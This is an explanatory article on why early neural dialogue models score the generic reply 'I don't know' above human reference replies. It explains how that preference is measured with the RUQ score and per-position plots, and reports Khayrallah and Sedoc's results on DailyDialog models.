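# Why dialogue models prefer "I don't know" to the informative replies they were trained on, and how the gap is measured

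## What does it mean for a dialogue model to prefer "I don't know"?

A dialogue model is a program that replies to what someone has written. Around 2015 researchers began to build such models by training neural networks on large collections of human conversation. They soon noticed that the networks answered many different prompts with the same few phrases, often "I don't know". The networks also "preferred" that phrase to informative replies, which means only that they assigned it a higher probability.

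In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a network on 20 million conversation pairs from film subtitles and listed its highest-scoring replies to three ordinary questions. They showed the top replies to each question beside some more specific ones from further down the list.

| Prompt | Highest-scoring replies | More specific replies, lower in the list |
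|---|---|---|
| What is your name? | "I don't know." −0.91; "I don't know, sir." −0.92; "Oh, my god!" −0.97 | "My name is Robert." −1.55; "My name is John." −1.58 |
| How old are you? | "I don't know." −0.79; "I'm fine." −1.06; "I'm not sure." −1.17 | "Twenty-five." −1.64; "Five." −1.66 |
| What are you doing? | "I don't know." −0.86; "I don't know!" −1.03; "Nothing." −1.06 | "I'm going home." −1.09; "I'm talking to you." −1.10 |

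The scores are log-probabilities averaged over the length of the reply, so they are all negative, and a score nearer zero means a more probable reply. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, −0.91 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.40 per word and −1.55 to about 0.21. The gap is much narrower for "What are you doing?", where "I'm going home." scores only slightly below "Nothing."

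Li and colleagues picked the specific replies by hand from the network's own candidates, not from the human replies in the training data. The lists therefore show that "I don't know." outranks sensible answers, but not that it outranks the reply a human gave.

### From token probabilities to a score

These lists came from a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that reads one text (the prompt) and writes another (the reply) one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, explains the design through machine translation. An encoder turns the incoming text into lists of numbers. A decoder uses those numbers and the tokens written so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

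Suppose the training data pair the prompt "What is your name?" with the human reply "My name is Robert.", called the reference reply. The network receives the prompt and computes a probability for each possible first token, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make "My" a little more probable. The network then receives "My", even if it would have picked a different token, and the procedure raises the probability of "name", and so on to the full stop. This is repeated for millions of pairs. The procedure never compares one whole reply with another or measures whether a reply is informative.

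By the chain rule, the probability of the whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. In an invented example, the tokens of "My name is Robert." have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9, so the reply has a probability of about 0.001. The tokens of "I don't know." have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, so that reply has a probability of about 0.043, which is higher mostly because "Robert" has a probability of only 0.01.

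Products like these shrink fast, and for a long text they fall below the smallest number a computer can store. Jurafsky gives this in his lecture slides as a reason for working with logarithms, and adds that adding is faster than multiplying. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so:

log P(reply | prompt) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

Each further token adds a negative number or zero to the sum, so longer replies tend to score lower. The usual correction is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives the per-token score. In the invented example, −6.94 over five tokens becomes −1.39, and −3.14 over four becomes −0.79.

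Correcting for length can change how large a preference looks. As a reply to "How old are you?", "I don't know." has an average log-likelihood of −0.79 per token, well above the −1.64 for "Twenty-five." If we count the replies as four tokens and two tokens, their total log-likelihoods are nearly equal, at −3.16 and −3.28.

### Choosing a reply from the scores

Decoding is the process of picking the tokens. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back, so it can miss the most probable sequence. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of "yes" and "ok". Greedy search starts with "yes", which has a probability of 0.5 compared with 0.4 for "ok", and ends with "yes yes", which has a probability of 0.20 compared with 0.28 for "ok ok".

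Beam search reduces the risk by extending several partial replies at each step and keeping only the best few. Translation systems generally keep between five and ten, while Li and colleagues kept 200. Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a less likely token sometimes appears. It is the most common method for large language models, according to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college.

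### Generic output and generic ranking

People who complain about "I don't know" often conflate two claims. The first is that a model outputs generic replies, which fit almost any prompt and tell the listener little. The second is that a model scores a generic reply above the reference reply. Either can be true without the other because the output depends on both the model and the decoding method, while the ranking depends only on the model.

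The best early evidence that generic replies can depend on how tokens are chosen comes from film scripts. In *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015) trained several networks on about 196,000 three-turn exchanges from 484 films. When they used beam search to look for the most probable third turn, most of the replies were generic, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". When they instead drew random samples from the same networks, the problem did not occur. The samples contained many topic-specific words and often seemed to keep to the subject of the conversation.

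Serban and colleagues report this as an observation, without counts. Li and colleagues measured a milder version of the same effect. On Twitter conversations, greedy search produced 14.8 different two-word sequences per hundred words of output, and beam search produced 10.7. They attribute the extra variety to search errors, since greedy search more often fails to find the high-probability reply.

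A model can rank "I don't know." above the reference on most prompts and still seldom output it. This can happen with sampling, or under beam search if a third reply outranks both. For example, a model might score "I'm Julia." highest and output it, while still scoring "I don't know." above the reference, "My name is Robert." A developer may also reorder the candidates afterwards, as Li and colleagues did with maximum mutual information (MMI), a criterion that penalises replies that are probable after any prompt. Conversely, a model could answer "I'm sorry" to everything and yet score each reference above "I don't know."

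*Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020) turns the claim about ranking into a diagnostic called Relative Utterance Quantity, which compares the score of "I don't know." with that of the reference. Khayrallah and Sedoc regard a preference for "I don't know." as a sign of a fundamental problem in the model that developers should fix before decoding. Someone who only samples from a model might reasonably care more about how often generic replies appear than about this preference.

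### The first reports

Chatbots gave stock replies long before they used neural networks. ELIZA, a program from 1966, searched the user's message for keywords. When it found none, it fell back on a generic reply or on a sentence from earlier in the conversation, as Jiwei Li recounts in his dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020). The neural models of 2015 learned their stock replies from data instead of having them written in by a programmer, and several groups encountered this behavior within months of each other.

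Shang, Lu and Li (2015), in *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, used 4.4 million post-and-reply pairs from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, and removed trivial replies like "wow" before training. They also gave generic replies lower marks in evaluation. In their example, a post about a football match, the reply "Unbelievable!" gets only a neutral mark because it is so general.

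In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015) worked with Twitter conversations and found that their best system's replies, though often plausible, "tend to be generic or commonplace". In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) reported "simple, short, sometimes unsatisfying answers" from a network they trained on film subtitles.

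Their printed conversations are more mixed than that complaint suggests. The network answered "i don't know" when asked about the purpose of emotions, but it gave its name as "i'm julia" and its year of birth as 1977. Li and colleagues also trained a network on film subtitles, and for nearly the same question about a name, it ranked "I don't know." first among its candidate replies. The two networks differed in size and in the amount of training data. The sample conversations show that a sequence-to-sequence model could answer such a question with a name, but they are too few to establish which difference mattered.

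Serban and colleagues believed they were the first to discuss the problem in detail. Li and colleagues then measured it. Four stock replies made up 32% of their standard model's output on the subtitle task: "Oh my god", "I don't know", "I don't know what you are talking about" and "I don't think that is a good idea". In the training data, 0.45% of sentences contained the words "I don't know". The two percentages measure slightly different things, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

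### Evasive and honest replies

An occasional "I don't know" would pass unnoticed in most conversations. Li and colleagues worried about an agent that always answers this way, which users may come to see as "uncooperative". Khayrallah and Sedoc call the repetition annoying and say it contributes nothing to the conversation.

Evidence from users of a different kind of system gives modest support for this. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021) reports a laboratory study of people talking to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The researchers picked out 135 exchanges in which Alexa may have given too little or too much information. Participants sometimes gave a lower rating because Alexa said too little, and they seemed less sensitive to it saying too much.

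"I don't know" can also be the right thing to say. Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation expect one another to follow maxims. The maxim of *quantity* is to give as much information as the exchange requires. The maxim of *quality* is to be truthful, and it includes a rule that *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities* gives as "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) takes the two maxims together to mean that speakers should make assertions with confidence proportional to what they are in a position to know. A speaker who has no answer meets that standard by admitting it.

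Khayrallah and Sedoc are concerned with the evasive reply, where the system outputs "I don't know." even though it could have given a fuller answer. Their example is the question "What color is grass?"

This distinction is hard to apply to the chatbots of 2015. A neural network has no age, so one could argue that "I don't know." is a more truthful reply to "How old are you?" than "Twenty-five.", which imitates some film character. But honesty doesn't explain the ranking well, because the second-ranked reply was "I'm fine.", which neither answers the question nor admits ignorance. Khayrallah and Sedoc largely avoid this difficulty by running their comparison on prompts from the training data. The network has already processed a human reply to each of those prompts, so a better answer was available to it, at least in that limited sense.

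### Data splits, training settings and overlap metrics

Training data are the pairs used to set the network's weights. Researchers hold back validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and test data to measure the finished model on new prompts. Serban and colleagues divided their corpus by film, with 484 films for training and 65 each for validation and testing, so that exchanges from one film could not appear in more than one set. Sordoni and colleagues stopped training once the error on held-out data began to rise, a common sign that a network has started to memorise its training data.

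Two training methods work against memorising more directly. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so that no prediction can depend on a few particular units. Label smoothing moves part of the target probability from the correct token to all the others. At a setting of 0.2, the correct token's target probability is roughly 0.8 instead of 1. Khayrallah and Sedoc started from label smoothing of 0.2 and dropout of 0.4. Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, had already suggested label smoothing as a cure for dull replies, though nobody had then published a test of the idea.

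Researchers often compare systems or settings by automatically scoring their output against reference replies, using metrics from machine translation. BLEU counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference, and penalises output that is too short. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms. Both suit translation better than conversation, where two good replies may share no words. Sordoni and colleagues scored each human reply against the other reference replies to the same message, and the human replies reached a BLEU of only 6.08 out of 100, compared with 0.33 for replies drawn at random.

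Shang and colleagues rejected BLEU and used human judges because no practical set of references could cover the range of suitable replies. Serban and colleagues also objected to overlap metrics because most tokens in their film dialogue were punctuation marks and pronouns. Such a metric mainly rewards a model for matching those tokens, including the pronoun and period in "I don't know."

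## How is the gap between "I don't know" and the reference reply measured?

Overlap metrics such as BLEU depend only on the words a model outputs, so they cannot show how the model ranks a reply it did not output. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2021) devised two measures, a score and a plot, that use the model's probabilities instead. They based both on a standard from the philosophy of language.

### Grice's maxims

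Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, sorted his maxims into four groups called quantity, quality, relation and manner. All four rest on the idea that people in conversation are usually cooperating. Khayrallah and Sedoc illustrate each group with a bad answer to the question "What color is grass?"

| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | An answer that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more | "I don't know." |
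| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | "Grass is purple." |
| Relation | Be relevant | "I like pizza." |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "is green grass usually." |

Grice compared the maxim of quantity to helping someone mend a car. If the person needs four screws, you should hand over four, not two or six. He was less sure that saying too much needs a separate rule against it, since it might only waste time and the maxim of relation might already cover it.

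A speaker can say too little because two of Grice's maxims clash. In one of his examples, two people are planning a holiday in France and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies "Somewhere in the South of France", which is less than the question calls for, because they lack adequate evidence to name a town. A speaker can also have the information and quietly hold it back, which may mislead the listener, as when someone who knows that grass is green answers "I don't know."

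That person would also be lying, which breaks the maxim of quality. To accuse a neural network of lying, we would have to settle what it believes. The maxim of quantity is easier to apply because a violation requires only that a better answer was available, and Khayrallah and Sedoc treat the reference reply as that better answer. They acknowledge that their comparison catches only some violations of quantity. For example, it would miss a model that gives too much detail in every answer.

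### The RUQ score

The RUQ score is the share of prompts for which the reference reply has a higher per-token score than "I don't know." To score each reply, an evaluator feeds the model the prompt and the finished reply, then records the probability the model assigns to each reply token in turn, a method called teacher forcing.

If s(y | x) is the per-token score of a reply *y* to a prompt *x*, the RUQ score for *N* prompts is:

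RUQ = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[ s(referenceᵢ | promptᵢ) > s("I don't know." | promptᵢ) ]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the prompts on which the reference reply ranks above "I don't know", and dividing by *N* gives their share of all prompts.

Researchers still use per-token scores to measure which answers a model favors. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces a language model's knowledge back to its training data, exponentiates the same average log-probability to get the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Exponentiating never changes which of two replies scores higher, so a RUQ score would be the same.

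*MARS* (2024), a paper on estimating how uncertain a model is, points out that length-normalised scores, such as the geometric mean, do not correspond to an actual probability distribution. For instance, a per-token score of −0.7 corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.5, but a four-token reply with that score has a probability of only about 0.06.

### An example with four prompts

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t". Then "I don't know." has five tokens, one more than in the earlier example.

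| Prompt | Reply | Log-probability of each token | Total | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What color is grass? | It's green. | It −0.9; 's −0.2; green −1.5; period −0.2 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| | I don't know. | I −1.6; don −1.2; 't −0.1; know −0.7; period −0.4 | −4.0 | −0.8 |
| Where did you go on vacation? | We went to Rome. | We −1.4; went −0.5; to −0.3; Rome −4.6; period −0.2 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| | I don't know. | I −0.9; don −1.5; 't −0.1; know −0.6; period −0.4 | −3.5 | −0.7 |
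| How do I get to the station? | Go straight ahead and turn left at the second traffic light. | Go −2.6; straight −1.0; ahead −0.9; and −0.7; turn −0.4; left −0.7; at −0.5; the −0.1; second −1.6; traffic −0.7; light −0.2; period −0.2 | −9.6 | −0.8 |
| | I don't know. | I −1.8; don −1.9; 't −0.1; know −0.8; period −0.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |
| Is the bank open today? | Yes. | Yes −1.6; period −0.6 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
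| | I don't know. | I −1.3; don −1.4; 't −0.1; know −0.7; period −0.5 | −4.0 | −0.8 |

The reference reply scores higher than "I don't know" on the questions about grass (−0.7 against −0.8) and the station (−0.8 against −1.0). It scores lower on the questions about the vacation (−1.4 against −0.7) and the bank (−1.1 against −0.8). The RUQ score is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 50%.

If we compared totals instead, the reference would still score higher on two of the four prompts, but the bank would replace the station as one of them. The reference totals −9.6 against −5.0 on the station, and −2.2 against −4.0 on the bank.

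### What dividing by length does

The per-token score depends only on how predictable the tokens are on average, so a long reply made of fairly predictable words can score higher than a short one. For the question about the station, dividing by length reverses the ranking of the two replies.

The RUQ score counts the directions as preferred on this prompt, but sampling from the model would produce "I don't know." about a hundred times as often. As whole replies, "I don't know." has a probability of about 0.0067 and the directions have a probability of about 0.00007. Whole-reply probability is the better guide to what sampling produces, but it is a poor test of whether the model favors generic content, because almost any short phrase would have a higher probability than a twelve-token reply.

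Multiple-choice tests of language models have the same problem. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that ranking answers of different lengths by total log-probability may often select the shortest one. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, gives the same warning and compares several corrections. It applies none when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", since each is a single token.

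Dividing by length can also overcorrect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, studied language models that recommend products by generating their titles. They sorted the products by title length into five groups that should have received equal shares of the recommendations. Ranking by totals favored short titles, and dividing by the number of tokens favored long ones. The models could choose only titles from a catalog, so long titles often contained stretches with few possible continuations, where easily predicted tokens raised the title's average.

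Long text can have an advantage even when no catalog restricts the model, as in dialogue. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, used one language model to score mathematical solutions that other models had written. The first token of each step tended to be improbable, and it lowered the average less in long steps. Two of their example steps begin with "But again". In an eight-token step, those two words have log-probabilities of −6.69 and −4.38, and the step averages −2.15. In a 67-token step, they have −5.48 and −3.56, and the step averages −0.41.

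If this holds for conversation, the RUQ comparison with "I don't know." favors long references over short ones like "Yes." Two dialogue datasets could then give different RUQ scores partly because people write longer replies in one of them.

The average per token also depends on how the tokenizer splits words. If a different one split "Rome" into "Ro" at −4.5 and "me" at −0.1, the total for "We went to Rome." would stay at −7.0, but the average would rise from −1.4 to about −1.2. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* describes dividing the total by the number of bytes instead, which removes this dependence. In the invented example, dividing by bytes leaves the winner unchanged on all four prompts.

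The same guide describes a correction that subtracts the log-probability the model gives the reply without a prompt, or with only a placeholder. "I don't know." is probable after almost any prompt, and probably also without one, so the subtraction would remove most of its advantage. The result would measure how much a prompt raises a reply's probability, which is close to what MMI rewards, and would no longer show which reply the model ranks higher.

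### The plot by token position

Khayrallah and Sedoc's plot grew out of work on machine translation. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) examined an English-to-French model that sometimes copied the English sentence instead of translating it. In the paper's two training data sets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the supposed translations were largely copies of the source sentence.

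To see how the model treated copies, the researchers took sentences outside the training data and scored the human translation, the beam search output and a copy of the English for each. They then plotted the average log-probability at each token position for each type of text. The model gave the first token of a copy a very low probability, which matched the rate of copying in the training data. After three tokens, it continued the copy with near certainty. This makes sense because a French sentence rarely begins with several English words unless the whole sentence is a copy.

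A per-token score would hide this pattern. Suppose the first token of a copy has a probability of 0.015 and each of the next nineteen has 0.95. The copy's per-token score is then −0.26, which is better than the score of any reply in the invented dialogue example.

The plot also helps explain when copies appear in the output. Beam search can reach a copy only if it keeps the improbable first word among its candidates, and a wider beam keeps more candidates. Ott and colleagues found that copies made up 2.6% of the output when the search kept one candidate and 3.5% when it kept twenty.

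Khayrallah and Sedoc applied this kind of plot to dialogue. Their RUQ plot has the token's position on one axis and the average log-probability at that position on the other. It compares four replies to each prompt:

- the reference
- the output of beam search
- "I don't know."
- "I don't know what to do."

The last two begin with the same words, so their values are identical until one ends and the other continues with "what". The longer phrase shows whether the model still favors a generic reply after that point.

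The beam-search output gives a sense of scale, but a gap between it and the reference is weak evidence of a fault, because a reference usually scores lower even when a model works well. In the French experiment, professional translators judged the model's output about as good as the human translations, but the model gave the tokens of the human translations much lower probabilities than those of its own output, where only 20% of tokens had a probability below 0.7. The comparison that matters for RUQ is between the reference and the two generic phrases.

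In their plots, "I don't know." scores relatively high from the first token, and for some models its lead over the reference widens toward the end. In translation, by contrast, the first token of a copy scores low. A narrow beam therefore tends to exclude copies, but it is less likely to exclude a reply whose first token scores well.

### How the plot and the count differ

The four invented prompts give these averages for the first six positions:

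| Position | Reference | References that reach this position | "I don't know." |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | 4 | −1.4 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 4 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 3 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 3 | −0.7 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 2 | −0.4 |
| 6 | −0.7 | 1 | – |

The plot shows where in a reply the model loses confidence, which the RUQ score of 50% does not. The reference does better than "I don't know" at the second position, where "I" could be followed by many words besides "don", and much worse at the fourth. The plot also shows the size of each gap, whereas RUQ counts a narrow loss on the bank example the same as a heavy loss on the vacation example.

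But one extreme value can distort an average. The references' low average at position 4 comes mostly from the word "Rome", at −4.6. Without it, the other two references would average −0.45 there, higher than "I don't know." The RUQ score limits the influence of such a word because each prompt adds at most one loss to the count, however unlikely its reference is.

The right-hand side of the plot needs careful reading because the reference average covers fewer prompts at each later position, leaving only those with longer replies. "I don't know." has the same five tokens after every prompt, so each of its points is an average over all four prompts. From the sixth position on, the reference line shows only the directions to the station. The reference line could rise because the short replies have dropped out, even if no individual reply became easier to predict as it went on.

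There may also be a real rise in log-probability. In Wang and colleagues' mathematical solutions, tokens near the end had higher log-probabilities than tokens near the beginning, which they attribute to the model growing more confident as the text continues. Conversational replies are far shorter, so the effect may be weaker there. An evaluator could separate this effect from the change in prompts by plotting only references of similar length.

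### Choices for the evaluator

RUQ works on either training or test prompts, but the result means something different in each case. The argument from quantity is easier to make on training prompts, because the model was trained on the reference, and no special test set is needed. But a model that has memorised its training replies will do well even if it can't answer anything new. On test prompts, the reference may contain a name or fact that the model could not have predicted. The models Khayrallah and Sedoc tested scored lower on test prompts than on training prompts, but the overall trend was the same.

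A preference for the generic reply might be desirable if the model had no way to know the answer. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) made a similar comparison with that case in mind in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*. They gave language models unfinished statements, such as "Allan Peiper was born in", about real people and people with invented names, and compared the average surprisal of specific completions with that of generic ones such as "his hometown". Surprisal is the negative log-probability, so a lower value means a more probable completion.

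For an invented person, no specific birthplace can be correct, so a careful speaker would choose the generic completion. The smaller models preferred generic completions, while the larger ones preferred specific completions even for invented people. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' preference may reflect a bias toward frequent words rather than caution. Neither this score nor RUQ can distinguish the two explanations on its own.

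The evaluator must also choose a generic phrase. Khayrallah and Sedoc use "I don't know." for the count and suggest other phrases for data sets that need them. The phrase should match the training text in form as well as meaning. For instance, the version of the dialogue data they downloaded was all in lower case, with punctuation split from the words. They restored normal capitalization and spacing before training, so "I don't know." had the same form as the training text.

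One could also compare the reference with the highest-scoring of several generic phrases. Adding a phrase to the list can only lower the RUQ score or leave it unchanged, so results are comparable only if they use the same list. Some human replies in the data may be "I don't know." The two scores are then equal, and the formula counts the tie as a loss for the reference, so an evaluator might reasonably exclude those prompts.

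Some data sets have several human replies to each prompt. Khayrallah and Sedoc used only one reference per prompt, but they recommend using the lowest-scoring one if there are more, since every valid reply should score higher than "I don't know." Suppose the question about the vacation had a second reference, "To the beach.", with a per-token score of −0.5. That reply would score higher than "I don't know." at −0.7, but the prompt would still count as a loss because "We went to Rome." scored −1.4. The test becomes stricter with each extra reference, since a model could fail on a prompt because of one unusual reply, even if it ranked nine others above "I don't know."

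The method should carry over to other languages, even those without a second model to judge the replies, because it doesn't need one. Speakers of another language may not fall back on a literal translation of "I don't know.", so it is safer to look for stock replies in the training data or the model's own output. The number of tokens in the stock reply will also vary with the language and the tokenizer. A Hungarian model and an English model that both have a RUQ score of 60% may not have the problem to the same degree.

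## How often did trained models prefer "I don't know"?

Khayrallah and Sedoc calculated RUQ scores for four dialogue models in 2021. The two with default training settings gave "I don't know." a higher score than the reference reply on most prompts, even prompts from their own training data. Better settings nearly removed this preference on training prompts, but all four models still preferred "I don't know." on most new prompts.

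### The four models

Khayrallah and Sedoc trained four models on DailyDialog, a collection of about 80,000 turns in which English learners practise everyday conversations about subjects like food and vacations. They trained two models on the original collection and two on a version from which they had removed replies that occur with many different prompts (entropy filtering). For each version, one model used default settings and the other used the best settings found in a search.

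All four were Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, with five layers in the encoder and five in the decoder. The published settings imply about 40 million weights, tiny by current standards. The researchers trained for up to 100 passes through the data and kept whichever saved version best predicted the validation replies. They generated replies with beam search, using ten candidates and no correction for length.

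The default settings came from FLORES, a benchmark for translating languages with little training data. There is some evidence against the concern that a weak default model made the problem look worse than it was. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *SMRT Chatbots*, had already trained a model on DailyDialog with FLORES settings, and it beat nearly all the published systems they compared it with on METEOR and two other automatic metrics. It still produced some poor replies, such as "I don't know what to eat" in response to a prompt about trying to eat only fruit, vegetables and chicken.

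### The search for better settings

Khayrallah and Sedoc were concerned that the models were overfitting on "I don't know", so most of the settings they varied limit memorisation.

| Setting | Values tried | Default | Tuned, original data | Tuned, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | 1,000 to 16,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
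| Dropout | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention and ReLU dropout | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Label smoothing | 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The vocabulary size is the number of different words and word pieces the model can process and produce. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Attention and ReLU dropout switch off random values inside each layer. The researchers varied both types of dropout and label smoothing in steps of 0.1.

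If they tried five vocabulary sizes, as the table implies, a full search would have meant training 4,725 models for each version of the data. They call their search very thorough and say it included values they expected to perform poorly, but they don't say how many models they trained.

For each version of the data, the researchers chose the model with the highest METEOR score, using several human replies per prompt as references. Choosing by METEOR did not guarantee a high RUQ score. They do not mention using a separate set of prompts to choose the models. If they chose and evaluated the models on the same test prompts, the tuned models' METEOR scores are probably a little too high.

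The search switched off ordinary dropout in both tuned models, although a concern about overfitting would normally lead to stronger dropout.

### Results on training and test prompts

The four models had these RUQ scores on their own training prompts and on new ones:

| Training data | Settings | RUQ score, training prompts | RUQ score, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Default | 28.5% | 12.2% |
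| Original | Tuned | 95.3% | 35.7% |
| Filtered | Default | 37.9% | 15.5% |
| Filtered | Tuned | 89.2% | 30.7% |

Khayrallah and Sedoc's default model preferred "I don't know." on 71.5% of training prompts and 87.8% of test prompts. With tuning, one model's rates were lower, at 4.7% on training prompts and 64.3% on test prompts. Khayrallah and Sedoc write in their abstract that tuning can reduce the preference to less than 5%, but this applies only to training prompts.

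Memorisation can produce a very high RUQ score on training prompts. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 4,000 has perfectly memorised "We went to Rome." under label smoothing of 0.4. It gives each correct token a probability of about 0.6 and every other token about 0.0001, so the reference has a per-token score of about −0.5. The first token of "I don't know." is wrong and scores about −9.2. Even if each of the other four tokens has a probability of 0.5, the reply's per-token score is about −2.4, well below the reference's.

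The test scores are therefore better evidence of how a model handles new prompts. Unpredictable names and facts may make a perfect test score impossible, but they hardly explain the default model's 12.2%, since people practising small talk don't often need to admit ignorance.

Filtering had a much smaller effect than tuning. With default settings, filtering raised the RUQ score by 9.4 percentage points on training prompts and 3.3 points on test prompts. Khayrallah and Sedoc report no repeat runs with different random starting weights, so the 3.3-point gain could be due to chance. With tuned settings, the model trained on filtered data scored lower on both sets of prompts than the one trained on the original data.

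The plots by token position agree with the counts. For the default models, "I don't know." and "I don't know what to do." score higher on average than the reference, even on training prompts. Tuning on the original data considerably improves the reference's position, more on training prompts than on test prompts. Filtering alone does not remove the preference for these generic replies.

The high score of "I don't know." at its first token is weak evidence that models prefer the phrase itself, because that token, "I", also begins many informative replies. The scores at later tokens, where the gap widens for some models, are stronger evidence.

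### Which settings made the difference?

The tuned models differ from the default ones in several settings, so the four scores can't isolate the effect of any one setting. But both models trained on filtered data used label smoothing of 0.2, and the RUQ score on training prompts rose from 37.9% with the default settings to 89.2% with the tuned ones, so a large improvement didn't require stronger label smoothing. Removing one type of dropout is the most likely cause, since it makes memorisation easier, although the vocabulary also shrank and the other type of dropout fell from 0.2 to 0.1.

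This complicates Jiang and de Rijke's suggestion that label smoothing would cure dull replies, but it does not refute it, because all four models used some label smoothing. A fair test would compare the RUQ scores of models that differ only in that setting. Khayrallah and Sedoc must have trained many such models in their search but published RUQ scores for only four.

They did draw two general lessons from the search:

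- A vocabulary of 4,000 to 8,000 words and word pieces helps. Their ten best systems all had vocabularies of 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000.
- Label smoothing also helps, but its effect depends on the size of the vocabulary.

Neither practice was universal at the time. Khayrallah and Sedoc note that two popular toolkits for building dialogue models, Hugging Face and ParlAI, did not include label smoothing. Many dialogue models of the period were probably trained without it, and their RUQ scores could be quite different from those of the default models here.

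### Agreement with METEOR

Tuning raised METEOR from 12.7 to 17.8 on the original data and from 13.2 to 17.2 on filtered data, though a second table in the same paper lists 16.9 instead of 17.2. The four models rank in the same order on METEOR and RUQ. The tuned model trained on the original data scored best of the four on all 14 automatic metrics that Khayrallah and Sedoc calculated.

Its replies were also more varied. Distinct two-word sequences made up 18.0% of all two-word sequences in its output, compared with 10.3% for the default model. In *SMRT Chatbots*, the figure for human replies was 38.9%.

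BLEU, which compared each output with the single original reply, rose from 3.0 to 12.9. The gain is surprising because BLEU measures exact word overlap, and because removing dropout tends to make a small model worse on new prompts. Conversations that appear more than once in DailyDialog could explain part of the increase, and perhaps part of the rise in RUQ on test prompts.

Khayrallah and Sedoc also compared METEOR and RUQ across the models in their search using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.9 for all models but only 0.6 for the top 20. They conclude that the two measures do not capture the same thing.

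The drop is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the search included settings that the researchers expected to do badly, and almost any two sensible measures will agree that a broken model is worse than a working one. In *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot*, Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) trained 1,750 Transformers on DailyDialog and found that other automatic metrics also agreed much better across all systems than among the best ones.

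In the same study, METEOR agreed poorly with most of the other metrics and often correlated negatively with them. A search that selected models by a different metric might therefore have ended with different settings, and so different RUQ scores.

### Human ratings

Human raters saw much less improvement in the models' replies than the automatic measures showed. Khayrallah and Sedoc chose 100 test prompts at random and had four crowdworkers rate each reply from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence and interestingness. They excluded workers whose ratings agreed too little with the others'.

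The instructions suggested an interestingness score of 1 for answering "What do you do for work?" with "I work." An evasive "I don't know" should lose points in the same way.

| Source of the reply | Fluency | Coherence | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Original data, default | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Original data, tuned | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered data, default | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
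| Filtered data, tuned | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

For models trained on the original data, tuning raised interestingness by only 0.1 and coherence by 0.3. The tuned model trained on filtered data gave the most interesting replies and had the second-highest RUQ score, but its replies were the least coherent. Khayrallah and Sedoc suggest that a better RUQ score may correspond to higher interestingness or higher coherence, and that other factors affect both ratings. They give no margins of error, so a difference of 0.1 may be due to chance.

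In head-to-head comparisons on 480 prompts, people chose the better of two replies or called a tie. On the original data, they preferred the default model 36.3% of the time and the tuned model 36.5% of the time, with ties in the remaining 27.2%. On the filtered data, the default model won 34.4% of the time and the tuned model 34.0%. People seemed to favor the original data over the filtered data, by 41.6% to 37.0% with default settings and by 42.4% to 38.5% with tuned settings.

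In *SMRT Chatbots*, people preferred a model trained on paraphrases of the human replies over the default model by 43.5% to 35.8%. That difference is statistically significant, so this kind of comparison can detect an improvement. The near-tie between default and tuned settings therefore suggests that tuning made little difference to how good people found the replies overall.

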